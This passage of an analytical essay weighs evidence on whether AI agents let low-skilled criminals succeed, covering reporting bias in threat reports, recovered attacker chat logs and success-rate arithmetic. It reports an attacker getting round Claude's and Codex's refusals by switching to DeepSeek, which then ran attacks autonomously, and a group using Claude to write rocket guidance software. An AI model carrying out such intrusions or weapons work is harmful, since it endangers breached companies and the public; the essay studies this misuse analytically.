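If OALABS judged the attacker's skill correctly, at least one person with little skill has used agents to breach 14 companies. This case can't be used to estimate the next novice's chance of success, because there is no count of the people who tried and gave up.

Reports usually don't include a count of failed targets either, so 14 reported breaches could mean a success rate of 70% (14 of 20 targets) or 0.7% (14 of 2,000). The political hacker's 14 out of 42 is a rare exception, but the 42 includes only the targets that Anthropic was able to track.

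Failed attacks also receive less attention because they have no victims to report them. Anthropic writes that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found. Refusals can go uncounted too, because an attacker can switch models. Hyrax's *DeepSeek Ran 460 Attacks Autonomously. Claude Said No* (2026) summarises a report by the security company Palo Alto Networks about an attacker who first tried Claude Code and Codex. Those agents did only peripheral tasks, and an agent running on DeepSeek, a model with downloadable weights, carried out the attacks after a single command.

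Recovered logs have a different bias, towards careless offenders. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, by Cisco's security research group Talos, studied records that attackers had left behind by mistake. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the people in those records ranged across all skill levels. Researchers found these attackers only because they made a mistake, so the records can't show how often novices escape notice. The records may also make AI-assisted criminals look less competent than they are, since the careful ones are missing.

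Carelessness is not a reliable sign of low skill, either. The September report describes an experienced data thief who ran a large automated operation and still exposed parts of it, including login details. OALABS's attacker may have been a beginner, but the failures to maintain secrecy don't prove it.

None of these reports has a comparison group. Opportunistic criminals scanned the internet for badly protected systems before AI, and some would have broken into some companies without an agent. A fairer estimate would come from following people of similar skill with and without agents and recording all their attempts. AI companies could at least publish how many low-skilled users attempted attacks and failed, although they would see only the attempts made with their own models.

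### Crimes that need more than a computer

An unreliable agent can still make a novice dangerous if the novice doesn't care who the victims are. If an agent has a 5% chance of breaching any one company, and each attempt is independent, then across 100 companies it will probably breach about five and has over a 99% chance of breaching at least one. Someone with a single physical project and time for three attempts, each with the same 5% chance, would have only a 14% chance of succeeding. The 14 companies are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would do on a task where the user can't switch to an easier target.

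The agent also learns the result of each attempted break-in within seconds. In a laboratory, the user has to do the work by hand and tell the AI what happened, and some of Active Site's participants failed at the lab work even with a workable plan. Anthropic describes a similar difficulty in the case of a weapons group in Yemen that used several instances of Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. The group already had expertise and hardware. Its field test appears to have failed, and within hours its members asked Claude why. Claude could run simulations, but it had to rely on the group for information about the real flight.

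Even fraud conducted entirely online can require human workers. One dating-app operation in the September report used thousands of AI characters but recruited real people for live video calls, about one for every three characters.

All five biological cases that Anthropic describes involve working scientists rather than novices, and the company doesn't claim that they intended harm. This is only weak support for the view that physical work still stops novices, because Anthropic's biological safeguards are designed mainly to keep novices from getting help with known weapons. A novice whose first questions were refused might never have done enough to become a case study.
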